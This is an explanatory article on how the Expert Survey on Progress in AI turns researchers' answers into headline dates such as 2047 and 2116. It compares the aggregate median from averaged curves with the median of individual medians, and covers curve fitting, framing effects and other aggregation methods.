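# Median of medians versus aggregate median in AI expert surveys

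## What the surveys asked and the dates they reported

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks published AI researchers about the future of artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, sent it out in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, reports the best-known result, a 50% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task by 2047.

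The 2047 date for human-level AI is a calculated figure, and possibly no respondent named it. The survey team fitted a curve to each of 1,714 sets of answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. The summary "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" makes the date sound like a typical respondent's answer. Other researchers in the same survey answered a question about all human occupations instead of all tasks, and the same calculation on their answers gave 2116.

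Each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, rather than a single expected year. These three points outline a *cumulative curve* (CDF, for cumulative distribution function), which shows the probability the respondent gives to the milestone having happened by each year. The respondent's *individual median* is the year in which the curve reaches 50%, meaning they think the milestone is as likely as not to have happened by then. This is a weaker claim than a prediction that it will happen in that year.

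One way to combine many forecasts into a single date is to put the individual medians in order and take the middle one, the *median of medians*. Another is to average everyone's probabilities for each year, which gives a *mean curve*, and take the year in which that curve reaches 50%, the *aggregate median*. AI Impacts calls the mean curve the "aggregate forecast". Both 2047 and 2116 are aggregate medians.

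The two methods can give different dates even with three people. Suppose Ana's individual median is 2030, Ben's is 2040 and Carla's is 2100. The median of medians is 2040. For that year, Ana gives a probability of 80%, Ben 50% and Carla 5%, which average to 45%, still below 50%. For 2045 they give 88%, 56% and 6%, which average to 50%, so the aggregate median is 2045.

### Who answered

The organizers of the first survey wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in 2015. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported 352 responses, a rate of 21%, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The second survey ran from June to August 2022 and also went to recent authors from those two conferences. It received 738 replies, about 17% of those invited.

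In October 2023 AI Impacts widened the pool to six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of the names on its list. Of these addresses, 1,607 failed, and 2,778 people, or 15% of the remaining 18,459, answered at least one question. The team offered everyone $50, based on a pilot that compared about a thousand researchers who were offered payment with about a thousand who were not.

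The wider pool of respondents probably did not by itself move the dates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the survey's 15% response rate by citing an analysis of 199 surveys. Their median response rate was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect only around 10%. The rate matters less than whether nonrespondents think differently from respondents. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, which gave researchers with strong views little to react to. However, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they tend to expect human-level AI sooner. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues,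 2024), the preprint of the journal paper, puts the difference at 11 years. Full participation by this group would therefore make the published date earlier, though probably not by much, because their response rate was only modestly below average.

No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. To fit in more questions, AI Impacts randomly assigns people to different versions and topics, so a given question usually gets far fewer answers than there are respondents. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of those who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it, and 90% answered the most-skipped question. Critics have mistaken the lower answer counts for mass skipping.

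Two of these random draws matter for the dates. The first decided whether a respondent was asked about tasks or occupations. The 2047 and 2116 dates therefore come from two random groups of researchers and don't show that any individual gave contradictory answers. The second decided the format in which each respondent gave probabilities throughout the survey.

### The two questions

The question about tasks concerns *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and the instructions add, "Think feasibility, not adoption." They are also to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the dates for HLMI are conditional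 on no disruption, such as a war or a ban, halting the field.

This is a high bar, higher than the one in earlier work. The 2016 team started from the definition in a previous expert survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required a machine only to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that surveys with less demanding definitions should, all else equal, produce earlier dates. "Human-level AI" is a loose label for HLMI, because a machine that matched people at most tasks, or beat them at all tasks but at a higher cost, would not qualify.

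The question about occupations concerns *full automation of labor* (FAOL), which is reached when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when people could build unaided machines that "carry out the task" at a lower cost and to a higher standard than humans do. The question repeats the jury-member exception and the reminder about feasibility.

In AI Impacts' questionnaire, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents answer questions about specific occupations before the question about full automation of labor (FAOL). They first estimate when four occupations will become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become fully automatable, and give estimates for that one too. Neither these questions nor the FAOL question includes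 the instruction to assume undisrupted science. Even so, the definitions look so similar that the gap between the answers needs explaining.

### The two answer formats

Half of the respondents get the *fixed-probabilities format*, in which they estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to have been reached. The other half get the *fixed-years format*, in which they estimate the probability that the milestone will be reached within each of three given numbers of years.

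In the 2022 questionnaire, the fixed years are 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI and 10, 20 and 50 for FAOL. AI Impacts gives the same three values for HLMI in 2023. The 2017 paper describes the fixed years of the first survey as 10, 25 and 50, without giving separate values for HLMI and FAOL.

Both formats collect three points on a respondent's cumulative probability curve, but only the fixed-probabilities format has every respondent state their median directly, as the year for 50%. In the fixed-years format, a respondent states a median only if one of their three probabilities happens to be 50%. For everyone else in that half of the sample, the analyst has to draw a curve through the three points and read the median from it. If someone gives full automation of labor a 20% chance within 50 years, the longest period they were asked about, their median is later than that, and how much later depends on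 the shape of the curve.

People also answer the two formats differently. In 2023, the HLMI answers reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format and after 34 years in the fixed-years format. This is a *framing effect*, a change in answers caused by how a question is posed rather than by its content, and it went in the same direction in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In their first paper, Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which format is more accurate, so they averaged the two. The later surveys used the same approach. Counted from 2023, the separate formats would have given dates of about 2040 and 2057, and the published date of 2047 is a compromise between them.

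### The published dates

The table gives the years in which the mean curve reached 10% and 50% in each survey. The 2016 results were published as numbers of years, which are added to 2016 here.

| Survey | Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | HLMI | 2025 | 2061 | most of the 352 respondents |
| 2016 | FAOL | 2036 | 2138 | a subset of the 352 |
| 2022 | HLMI | 2029 | 2060 | a subset of the 738 |
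| 2022 | FAOL | – | 2164 | a subset of the 738 |
| 2023 | HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 1,714 |
| 2023 | FAOL | 2037 | 2116 | 774 |

For FAOL in 2022, the main text of the preprint gives only the 50% date, hence the dash.

Some of these figures have more than one published version. The 2017 paper puts a 50% chance of full automation of labor 122 years away, which gives 2138, while the journal paper on the later surveys lists the 2016 result as 2136. The 2017 paper's abstract rounds the figure to 120 years, which may be where 2136 comes from. Grace (2022) first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, and it became 2060 after what the 2024 preprint describes as small code changes and improvements to data cleaning. Differences of a year or two do not matter for anything the surveys are used for, but they show that the dates depend on the procedure used to calculate them.

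In the 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues compare their result with a survey by Toby Walsh, who had put almost the same question to AI and robotics experts. There they give their own respondents' date for a 50% chance of HLMI as 2057 instead of 2061. A footnote calls the difference between the surveys a difference "in medians". The 2057 date may be a median of individual answers, used to match Walsh's median, but this is a guess because the comparison includes no calculation.

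Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI hardly changed, going from 2061 to 2060, while the date for FAOL moved later by 26 years. By the 2023 survey, little more than a year later, the HLMI date had moved earlier by 13 years and the FAOL date by 48. Grace and colleagues tested the 2023 shifts using only respondents in the fixed-probabilities format and found both statistically significant (p = .0001 for HLMI, p = .0052 for FAOL). The shift toward earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 is therefore better established than the exact dates.

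The 10% dates, which matter most to anyone concerned with early arrival, have changed much less than the headline 50% dates. For HLMI, they differ by at most four years across the three surveys. For FAOL, the 10% date is one year later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey, although the 50% date is about two decades earlier.

AI Impacts has a third, less quoted way of asking about human-level performance. Respondents name the area of AI they have worked in longest and estimate how much of the distance to human-level ability it has covered since they began. In the 2023 survey, the median projection was that the respondent's own area would reach human level in 19 years if progress continued at the same pace. The researchers' combined answers to the direct questions were 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL. The 19-year projection is much closer to the HLMI figure, but it is only a loose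 check because it covers single areas of research rather than everything at once.

The fourth survey took place in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote in the *FAQ* that its results were coming soon, and AI Impacts has since announced them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents in 2023. "Sooner" suggests that expected dates moved earlier again, but the announcement gives no year for HLMI or FAOL, so the table stops at 2023.

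The reported dates all depend on two steps between the raw answers and the published year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis for AI Impacts, identifies these as fitting a continuous distribution to each response and then aggregating the distributions. Each step involves choices that the respondents did not make.

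## Two ways to combine many forecasts into one

AI Impacts turns each respondent's three answers into a full curve before combining the forecasts. It needs curves because the two answer formats collect different points, which can't be averaged directly. Adamczewski points out that comparing surveys also requires curves, because "within 10 years" meant 2032 to respondents in 2022 and 2033 to those in 2023.

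Grace and colleagues cleaned some of the 2023 answers before combining them. They removed the answers in which 196 people gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible for a cumulative curve. They subtracted 2023 when someone had typed a calendar year, such as 2033, instead of a number of years, and they replaced "never" or "infinity" with 100,000,000 years.

The team then fits a *gamma distribution*, a family of curves often used for waiting times, to the three points. A shape k and a scale θ determine each gamma curve. The probability density at time t is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), and adding up the density from zero to t gives the cumulative curve, which rises from 0% toward 100%. A larger θ stretches the curve over a longer period. For a given average wait, a larger k concentrates the rise in a shorter period, which fits someone who is fairly sure about the timing.

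To choose k and θ, the software minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the respondent's probabilities and the curve's:

Σ (pⱼ − F(tⱼ))²

Here pⱼ is the probability the respondent gave for time tⱼ, and F(tⱼ) is the height of the curve at that time. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ of about 17 years fits these answers well, giving 10%, 50% and 88%. The respondent never sees this curve. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace calls such curves "attempted reconstructions" of people's probabilities.

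### Averaging the curves

With n respondents and a fitted curve Fᵢ for each, the mean curve is

F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

The aggregate median is the year in which the mean curve, F(t), reaches 0.5. The surveys have used this method since the first one, and the paper on that survey, by Grace and colleagues, calls the averaged curve by its statistical name, a *mixture* distribution. If you pick one respondent at random and then draw an arrival year at random from that person's curve, F(t) is the chance that the year drawn is t or earlier. The year drawn therefore has a 50% chance of being no later than the aggregate median.

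Averaging probabilities is a conventional choice. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013), in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*, call simple averaging the most widely used procedure for combining expert judgments, although they propose a different one.

The word "median" is confusing here because the aggregate median is the median of an average. The 2016 survey's paper labels a chart of such dates "Timeline of Median Estimates", and a 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes 2047 as a "median estimate". A reader would naturally take that to mean the middle respondent's estimate, which is how the phrase reads in an earlier survey. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) says "the median estimate of respondents" was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050.

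### Taking the middle instead

The median curve uses the same fitted curves but takes the middle value for each year instead of the average, with all the respondents' probabilities ranked from lowest to highest. The resulting curve may not match any one respondent's, because different people can supply the middle value in different years if their curves cross.

Although the median of medians orders years rather than probabilities, it is exactly where the median curve reaches 50%, provided that the number of respondents is odd and every curve rises without flat stretches.

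For an odd number of respondents, taking the middle probability for each year gives the same median curve as taking the middle year for each probability. Suppose there are five respondents. A respondent's probability for any year t is at least 50% exactly when their individual median is t or earlier. The middle of the five probabilities is therefore at least 50% exactly when at least three of the individual medians are t or earlier, which is also exactly when the middle individual median is t or earlier. So the middle probability first reaches 50% in the year of the middle individual median. The same argument works for any odd number of respondents and any other probability level, such as 20% or 80%.

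Adamczewski relied on this equivalence in his reanalysis, where he said it was probably a theorem and asked readers for a proof or a counterexample. Hora and colleagues had shown it a decade earlier, under certain conditions. Taylor and Meng (2023) extended the result in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*. They treat the middle probability as a median taken vertically on the graph and the middle year as a median taken horizontally. They prove that, for an odd number of curves, a median taken along any slanted line between those two directions gives the same curve.

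With an even number of respondents there is no single middle value, so the usual convention is to average the two middle values. The two methods can then give different results. For two respondents whose curves have the form 1 − 2^(−t/m), with individual medians m of 10 and 30 years, the median of medians is 20 years, but the median curve reaches 50% after about 16.5 years. In 2023, HLMI and FAOL each had an even number of answers. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the 50% point of the median curve must still fall between the two middle individual medians, and among hundreds of respondents those are usually close together.

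### An example with three respondents

Suppose Dan, Eva and Frank have individual medians of 5, 40 and 200 years, and each person's curve is 1 − 2^(−t/m), where t is the number of years and m is that person's median. This is the gamma curve with shape k = 1, which reaches 50% after m years, 75% after 2m and 87.5% after 3m.

The three curves never cross, so Eva's is always the middle one and is therefore the median curve. The mean curve reaches 50% when the three probabilities add up to 150%, which happens in about year 31. By then Dan is at 99%, Eva at 42% and Frank at 10%.

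The table gives the years at which each combined curve reaches 20%, 50% and 80%, first with Frank's median at 200 years and then at 2,000. It also includes a third method, which averages the respondents' years at each probability.

| Frank's median | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Median curve | 13 | 40 | 93 |
| 200 | Mean curve | 5 | 31 | 173 |
| 200 | Average of years | 26 | 82 | 190 |
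| 2,000 | Median curve | 13 | 40 | 93 |
| 2,000 | Mean curve | 5 | 39 | 1,474 |
| 2,000 | Average of years | 219 | 682 | 1,583 |

When Frank's median moves from 200 to 2,000 years, the median of medians stays at 40, because Frank's median was already later than Eva's and moving it further out doesn't change the order. The plain average of the individual medians rises from 82 to 682.

The aggregate median moves from 31 to 39 years. Frank's probability for year 31 drops from 10% to 1%, which lowers the average for that year by three percentage points, and Eva's rising probability takes another eight years to make up the loss. Lowering Frank's probability further has little effect because it is already close to zero. Even if he gave the milestone no chance of ever happening, the aggregate median would only reach about 40 years. Dan's probability would be almost 100% by then and Frank's would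 be 0%, so the two would average about 50%, and the mean curve would pass 50% at about the time Eva's does.

So the aggregate median depends on how far away the dissenters' forecasts are, but only within limits. One of n people can shift the mean curve by at most 1/n at any date, which is about 0.06 of a percentage point for the 1,714 HLMI answers. One person can move the dates at the high end of the curve much further. Frank's change of mind pushes the 80% point from 173 years to 1,474, because the mean curve cannot rise from 67% to 80% unless his own curve rises too.

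The median of medians can also hide a large change of opinion, because it ignores distance. If Frank is back at 200 years and Dan, the optimist, now has a median of 39 years instead of 5, the median of medians is still 40, since Eva is still in the middle. The aggregate median, however, rises from 31 to 61.

The aggregate median can be earlier or later than the median of medians. It was five years later with Ana, Ben and Carla, and it is nine years earlier with Dan, Eva and Frank's original forecasts. The direction depends on the probabilities the others give for the year when the middle person reaches 50%. When Eva reaches 50% in year 40, Dan is at nearly 100% and Frank at 13%, so the average is already 54%. When Ben reached 50%, Ana was at 80% and Carla at 5%, so the average was only 45%.

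Averaging probabilities and averaging years give distributions with the same mean, but the distribution from averaging probabilities is at least as spread out. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reviews this known result. In the original example, the mean wait is about 118 years under both methods, although the 50% points are 31 and 82 years.

Averaging years doesn't work for the survey, though, because answers have no upper limit. Adamczewski found that the mean answer to the 50% question about FAOL, in the fixed-probabilities format, was about 784,000 years. A few "never" answers entered as 100,000,000 years would be enough to produce that mean.

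He also considered converting the probabilities to odds and taking their geometric mean, which is more sensitive to strong doubts than the mean curve is. If two people give probabilities of 1% and 10%, the average is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is about 3.2%. If the more doubtful person says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to about 1.0%. But a single probability of zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever everyone else thinks, and in almost any year many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. That left him with the mean and the median of the probabilities as workable options.

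### What the gamma curve adds to the answers

Both methods combine curves fitted to each person's answers, and a fitted curve can differ from those answers. A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three.

If the respondent from earlier, who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, had instead given 150 as the last answer, they would think the milestone will probably come fairly soon but see a real chance of a very long delay. The best-fitting gamma curve would still pass almost exactly through the first two points, but it would give a probability above 99.9% at 150 years, where the respondent said 90%.

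The cause is the squared error. No curve can go above 100%, so overshooting a 90% answer can add at most (1.0 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the error. The same limit applies to undershooting a 10% answer. Missing the 50% answer can add up to 0.25, so when three points don't fit together, the curve with the smallest total error often misses one of the outer two. In the worst fits that Adamczewski examined, the point that the curve missed was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives it 99.98%. This reduces the chance that it takes longer from one in ten to about one in five thousand.

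He recommends replacing squared error with the *log loss*:

−Σ [pⱼ log F(tⱼ) + (1 − pⱼ) log(1 − F(tⱼ))]

If a respondent says 90%, this penalty grows without limit as the curve approaches 100%, so a curve that misses the answer badly is now penalized heavily. The penalty still can't make a two-parameter curve fit three points. To match all three exactly, Adamczewski designed "flexible" curves that interpolate smoothly between them. His method for constructing the curves is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can check the results.

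Switching from squared error to log loss or flexible curves hardly changes the mean curve, even though Adamczewski informally estimates that squared error fits more than 15% of the answers extremely badly. Two other standard families of curves also had little effect. Adamczewski suggests that this may be because most of the fits are acceptable, but he admits he does not fully understand it. Part of the explanation is probably that the mean curve, like squared error, is not very sensitive to errors at extreme probabilities. Going from 90% to 99.98% changes the odds enormously, but it adds only ten percentage points to one person's probability in that year, and averaging divides those ten points by the number of respondents. The median of medians is even less sensitive to the bad fits, because they preserve the 50% answer.

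The poor fits are therefore a good reason to distrust any single person's reconstructed curve, and a weak reason to distrust 2047.

### The assumption that it will happen eventually

Even with a better fit, the procedure assumes every respondent is certain that machines will eventually do everything better and more cheaply than people, because every gamma curve approaches 100% over time. It therefore cannot represent the view that this may never happen.

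Suppose someone answers 20 years for 10%, 100 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. This coherent view leaves more than a 10% chance that the milestone will never arrive. Data cleaning changes the third answer to 90% at 100,000,000 years. The gamma curve goes through the first two points and passes 99% in well under a thousand years. Missing the third answer adds 0.01 to the fitting error, and the fitted curve no longer reflects the respondent's doubt that the milestone will ever arrive. Grace and colleagues report that their results did not depend on the number they substituted for "never", as one would expect if that answer doesn't affect the curve.

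In the fixed-years format, respondents can't write "never". They can only give low probabilities for the periods in the question. For FAOL, the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates imply that at least 15% of those asked in this format gave a probability of zero for all three periods, the longest of which was 50 years. A curve that starts to rise after 100 years fits three zeros as well as one that starts to rise after 10,000, so the date of the rise comes from the fitting software rather than the respondent's answers.

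This assumption guarantees that both methods always produce a date. If individual forecasts could level off below 100%, the mean curve might never reach 50%. For example, if one respondent were certain of eventual arrival and two would never go above 20%, the mean would peak at 47% and there would be no aggregate median. There would be no median of medians either, since two of the three would have no individual median. The median of medians still exists as long as fewer than half of the respondents lack an individual median, because they can be ranked last without being assigned a date.

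The 2047 date for HLMI is not very exposed to the problem. It lies 24 years after the survey, within the 40 years covered by the fixed-years question for HLMI, so respondents in both formats gave information about that part of the curve. The 2116 date for FAOL lies 93 years out, but the fixed-years question for FAOL stops at 50. For the half of the sample that received the fixed-years question, the part of the curve that determines the date is entirely extrapolated, and the curve is required to reach 100%.

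## What the choice changes in the 2023 results, and which method is better

In December 2024 Adamczewski drew both a mean curve and a median curve from the 2023 answers about HLMI, FAOL and the survey's four occupations. In every case, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so it gives later dates for low probabilities, earlier dates for high ones and a narrower range between them. The 50% year changes little. In a footnote to the reanalysis, he describes the published 50% years for HLMI and FAOL as "very similar" to those from his own method.

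The reanalysis is better known for the different dates in Adamczewski's headline curve, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the published 2047, mostly because the curve also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, and the FAOL dates are later. The 26-year gap therefore overstates the effect of switching to the median.

Isolating the effect of the median requires a mean curve for the same pool. That curve would lie halfway between the separate mean curves for HLMI and FAOL. Linear interpolation between the published points of those two curves puts it at 20% in about 2037 and at 50% in the 2070s. In 2110 it would be at 65%, the average of 80% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL.

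| Answers | Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean curve | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean curve | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equal weight | Mean curve (rough estimate) | 2037 | 2070s | after 2110 |
| Both, equal weight | Median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The last two rows use the same answers, but the median curve reaches 20% about 11 years later than the mean curve and reaches 80% earlier, probably by many decades. The two curves reach 50% only a few years apart.

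In Adamczewski's code, the mean curve for FAOL reaches 50% in 2110, six years earlier than in the published paper. He rewrote the analysis from scratch, which may explain the difference. The 2843 date deserves little trust because it is 820 years after the survey, far beyond the 50 years that the fixed-years question covers.

### What the raw answers show

The difference between the two methods already appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting doesn't cause it. The average and the median are easy to compare in the fixed-years format because everyone gave probabilities for the same periods.

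| Milestone | Period | Average probability | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| HLMI | 20 years | 35% | 30% |
| HLMI | 40 years | 55% | 50% |
| FAOL | 10 years | 6% | 0% |
| FAOL | 20 years | 12% | 2% |
| FAOL | 50 years | 25% | 10% |

The average is higher in every row. For FAOL within 50 years, it is about two and a half times the median.

The raw HLMI answers also give a median of medians for each format. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years (2043, counting from 2023), while the mean curve from Grace and colleagues reaches 50% at 17 years. In the fixed-years format, the median probability was 50% at 40 years (2063), while the mean curve reaches 50% at 34 years.

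The middle value of a combined group always lies between the middle values of its two parts. The median of medians for all HLMI respondents therefore lies between 2043 and 2063, and is probably a few years later than the published 2047.

For FAOL, the same check works only in the fixed-probabilities format, where the median answer for a 50% chance was 70 years, or 2093. The fixed-years format doesn't give a 50% date because the longest period it asked about was 50 years, and the median probability at that point was only 10%.

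### Skewed answers and opposing camps

The average and the median differ because the answers are skewed. In the fixed-years format, half of the HLMI respondents gave a probability of 10% or less for the next 10 years, but at least 15% of them gave 50% or more. These high answers pull the average up to 18%. For distant years the skew reverses, because most respondents gave answers close to 100% and a minority gave lower ones that pull the average down.

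The FAOL answers are more extreme than the HLMI answers. Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities for several years. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority were very low, with a tail of high ones. For 2080 and 2100, there were two big clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. For 2500, a majority of respondents considered full automation nearly certain, but the average probability was still much lower. The HLMI answers never formed two clusters like these.

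The survey's procedure may cause some of the split. For respondents in the fixed-years format, their positions in 2080 and 2100 come from the fitted curves. The two formats also push answers in different directions.

When opinion is this divided, the median can be unstable. Suppose 51 of 100 people give a probability of 5% and 49 give 95%. The median is 5% and the average is 49%. If two people switch from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the average rises only to 51%. The average reflects the nearly even split, but it doesn't describe a typical opinion, because nobody gave an answer near 50%.

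### The confidence band and the spread of opinion

The published charts show a narrow 95% confidence band around the mean curve. The band measures how much the curve might have differed with another sample of similar researchers, not how much the researchers agree. Even if individual probabilities for a given year have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, a very wide spread, an average over 1,714 people has a 95% margin of error of less than two points. Grace and colleagues warn that the band is thinner for 2023 than for 2022 because the sample was larger, not because the forecasts had converged.

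Adamczewski shades only the middle half of the individual curves, because a band containing 95% of them would cover almost the whole chart. In his pooled data, the middle half of respondents gave full automation between a 1% and a 60% chance by 2048, and between a 25% and a 100% chance by 2103. He rated his confidence that showing this range is an improvement as "very high", and his confidence that switching to the median is an improvement as "very low".

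### Which curve is the better forecast

Adamczewski chose the median merely because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. The better reasons for choosing either method concern what to do with disagreement. The spread of the mean curve, measured as a variance, has two parts:

Variance of the mean curve = average variance of the individual curves + variance of the individual means

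The second part grows as people disagree, so the mean curve is at least as spread out as the individual curves are on average.

This extra width is a fault if the experts are *calibrated*, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Several calibrated experts with separate information should together know more than any one of them, but averaging makes the combined forecast less certain. The mathematical results in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) imply that the average of such forecasts is underconfident. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), this underconfidence grows with the diversity of the crowd. Hora and colleagues showed that the median curve is better calibrated than the mean curve when experts are independent and well calibrated.

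ESPAI respondents probably meet neither condition. They publish at the same conferences and follow the same news, so they are likely to share errors. Their calibration is also doubtful, since changing the answer format doubles the expected time to HLMI. Grace and colleagues add that when answers differ this much, only a limited number can be close to the truth.

The mean curve's extra width is useful if individuals are overconfident. Suppose nine people are each certain that a milestone will arrive in a particular year, and they name nine different years. The mean curve spreads the probability over all nine years. The median curve jumps from 0% to 100% in the fifth of those years, so it is as overconfident as the individual forecasts.

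*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a paper on combining epidemic models, recommends choosing a method based on the source of the disagreement. Averaging probabilities is appropriate if the disagreement is meaningful, and averaging years if it resembles sampling error around a shared view. Two opposed camps on FAOL don't look like sampling error, although the effect of the answer format suggests some of the spread is noise.

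The median's main advantage is that extreme answers have little effect on it. *Learning to forecast* (2022) also notes this, using COVID-19 forecasts as an example. As with Dan, Eva and Frank, the advantage matters little for the 50% date and much more for the 80% date.

The mean curve is therefore better for estimating the chance of early arrival, because a minority of optimists may know something the majority has missed. The median curve better describes what a middle respondent thinks. Neither is a good guide to the 80% date, because the mean curve's date depends on how the fitting software extends the doubters' curves, and the median curve largely ignores the doubters.

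### Averaging years or odds instead

Quantile averaging, which averages the respondents' years at each probability, has performed well elsewhere. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl and colleagues, 2013) tested it on professional forecasts of GDP growth and inflation. Quantile averaging beat probability averaging whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites later work by Busetti in which quantile averaging also did better when the individual forecasts had large biases. However, Taylor and Meng find conflicting recommendations in the literature and suggest choosing between the methods empirically for each application.

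But forecasts of growth and inflation fall within a fairly narrow range, while a few extreme answers distort the mean for HLMI, as they do for FAOL. In the fixed-probabilities format, the mean answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 1,310 years, compared with a median of 20. The mean answer for a 90% chance was about 457,000 years, which is almost exactly what four answers of "never" among 875 respondents would produce.

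Quantile averaging can make a date that hardly anyone expects look the most likely, even without extreme answers. Fakoor and colleagues combine two bell curves centered on 1 and 3. Averaging the probabilities keeps both peaks, but averaging the quantiles with equal weights gives a single peak at 2, where both curves are low. Averaging the quantiles of the two FAOL camps would similarly hide their disagreement.

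The geometric mean of odds fails when answers are 0% or 100%. A single such answer makes the result 0% or 100% regardless of the other answers, and if both are present the result is undefined. Rounding makes this worse, because computers store numbers near 0 more precisely than numbers near 1. A fitted probability just below 100% can round to exactly 100%, while one equally close to 0% doesn't round to 0%. Better software could fix the rounding, but not the many answers of 0% or 100% that respondents typed themselves.

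Adamczewski tried replacing the most extreme probabilities with a less extreme limit, a technique called winsorizing. The result depends heavily on the limit. If three people answer 50%, 50% and 0%, raising the zero to 10% gives a combined probability of 32%, raising it to 1% gives 18%, and raising it to 0.1% gives 9%. The ordinary average of the original answers is 33%.

In the survey data, the mean curve roughly matches the geometric mean of odds with probabilities limited to between about 10% and 90%. Adamczewski finds these limits too strict, because the fixed-probabilities format asked for dates at 10% and 90%. This is a fair criticism of the mean, but it isn't a reason to prefer the median, which ignores how far answers lie from the middle.

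A recent theoretical result offers little help in choosing between the methods. Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, look for the rule with the best worst-case performance when experts report medians and the outcome has known limits. Their rule moves the average reported median toward the midpoint of the possible range, giving the average a weight of only 1/n for n experts. An arrival date has no upper limit, so its range has no midpoint, and the answers of 1,714 respondents would barely affect the result. The rule also produces a single number instead of a curve.

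### Medians in other surveys

Many surveys report medians of individual answers, so their dates, including Müller and Bostrom's 2040–2050 for high-level machine intelligence, are not directly comparable with 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the answer of the "median expert" on its panel. For example, in late 2025 the median expert gave a 50% chance that at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by the end of 2032.

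In some surveys, people name the year by which they think a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. The closest ESPAI equivalent is the median answer in the fixed-probabilities format, which is 2043 for HLMI. The surveys may still define the milestone differently.

Sources also cite both kinds of date for the 2016 ESPAI. Levermore (2023), writing for the research organization Rethink Priorities, gives the survey's median forecast for human-level AI as 2056. This matches the median fixed-probabilities answer of 40 years, while the aggregate median for both formats combined was 2061.

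### How the milestone forecasts have fared

The survey also asks about narrower tasks, some of which AI has since achieved. Levermore checked the 2016 forecasts for 32 of them in February 2023. He judged that AI had achieved 10, and estimated that the respondents had expected about nine. He also calculated a *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. The forecasts scored 0.21, only modestly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Making every date 1.5 times sooner or later made the score worse.

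Levermore used the median fixed-probabilities answers and didn't score a mean curve, so his result can't show which method is better. His scoring was also rough, because he used the lower probability when a date fell between two forecast years and had to judge for himself whether AI had achieved each task.

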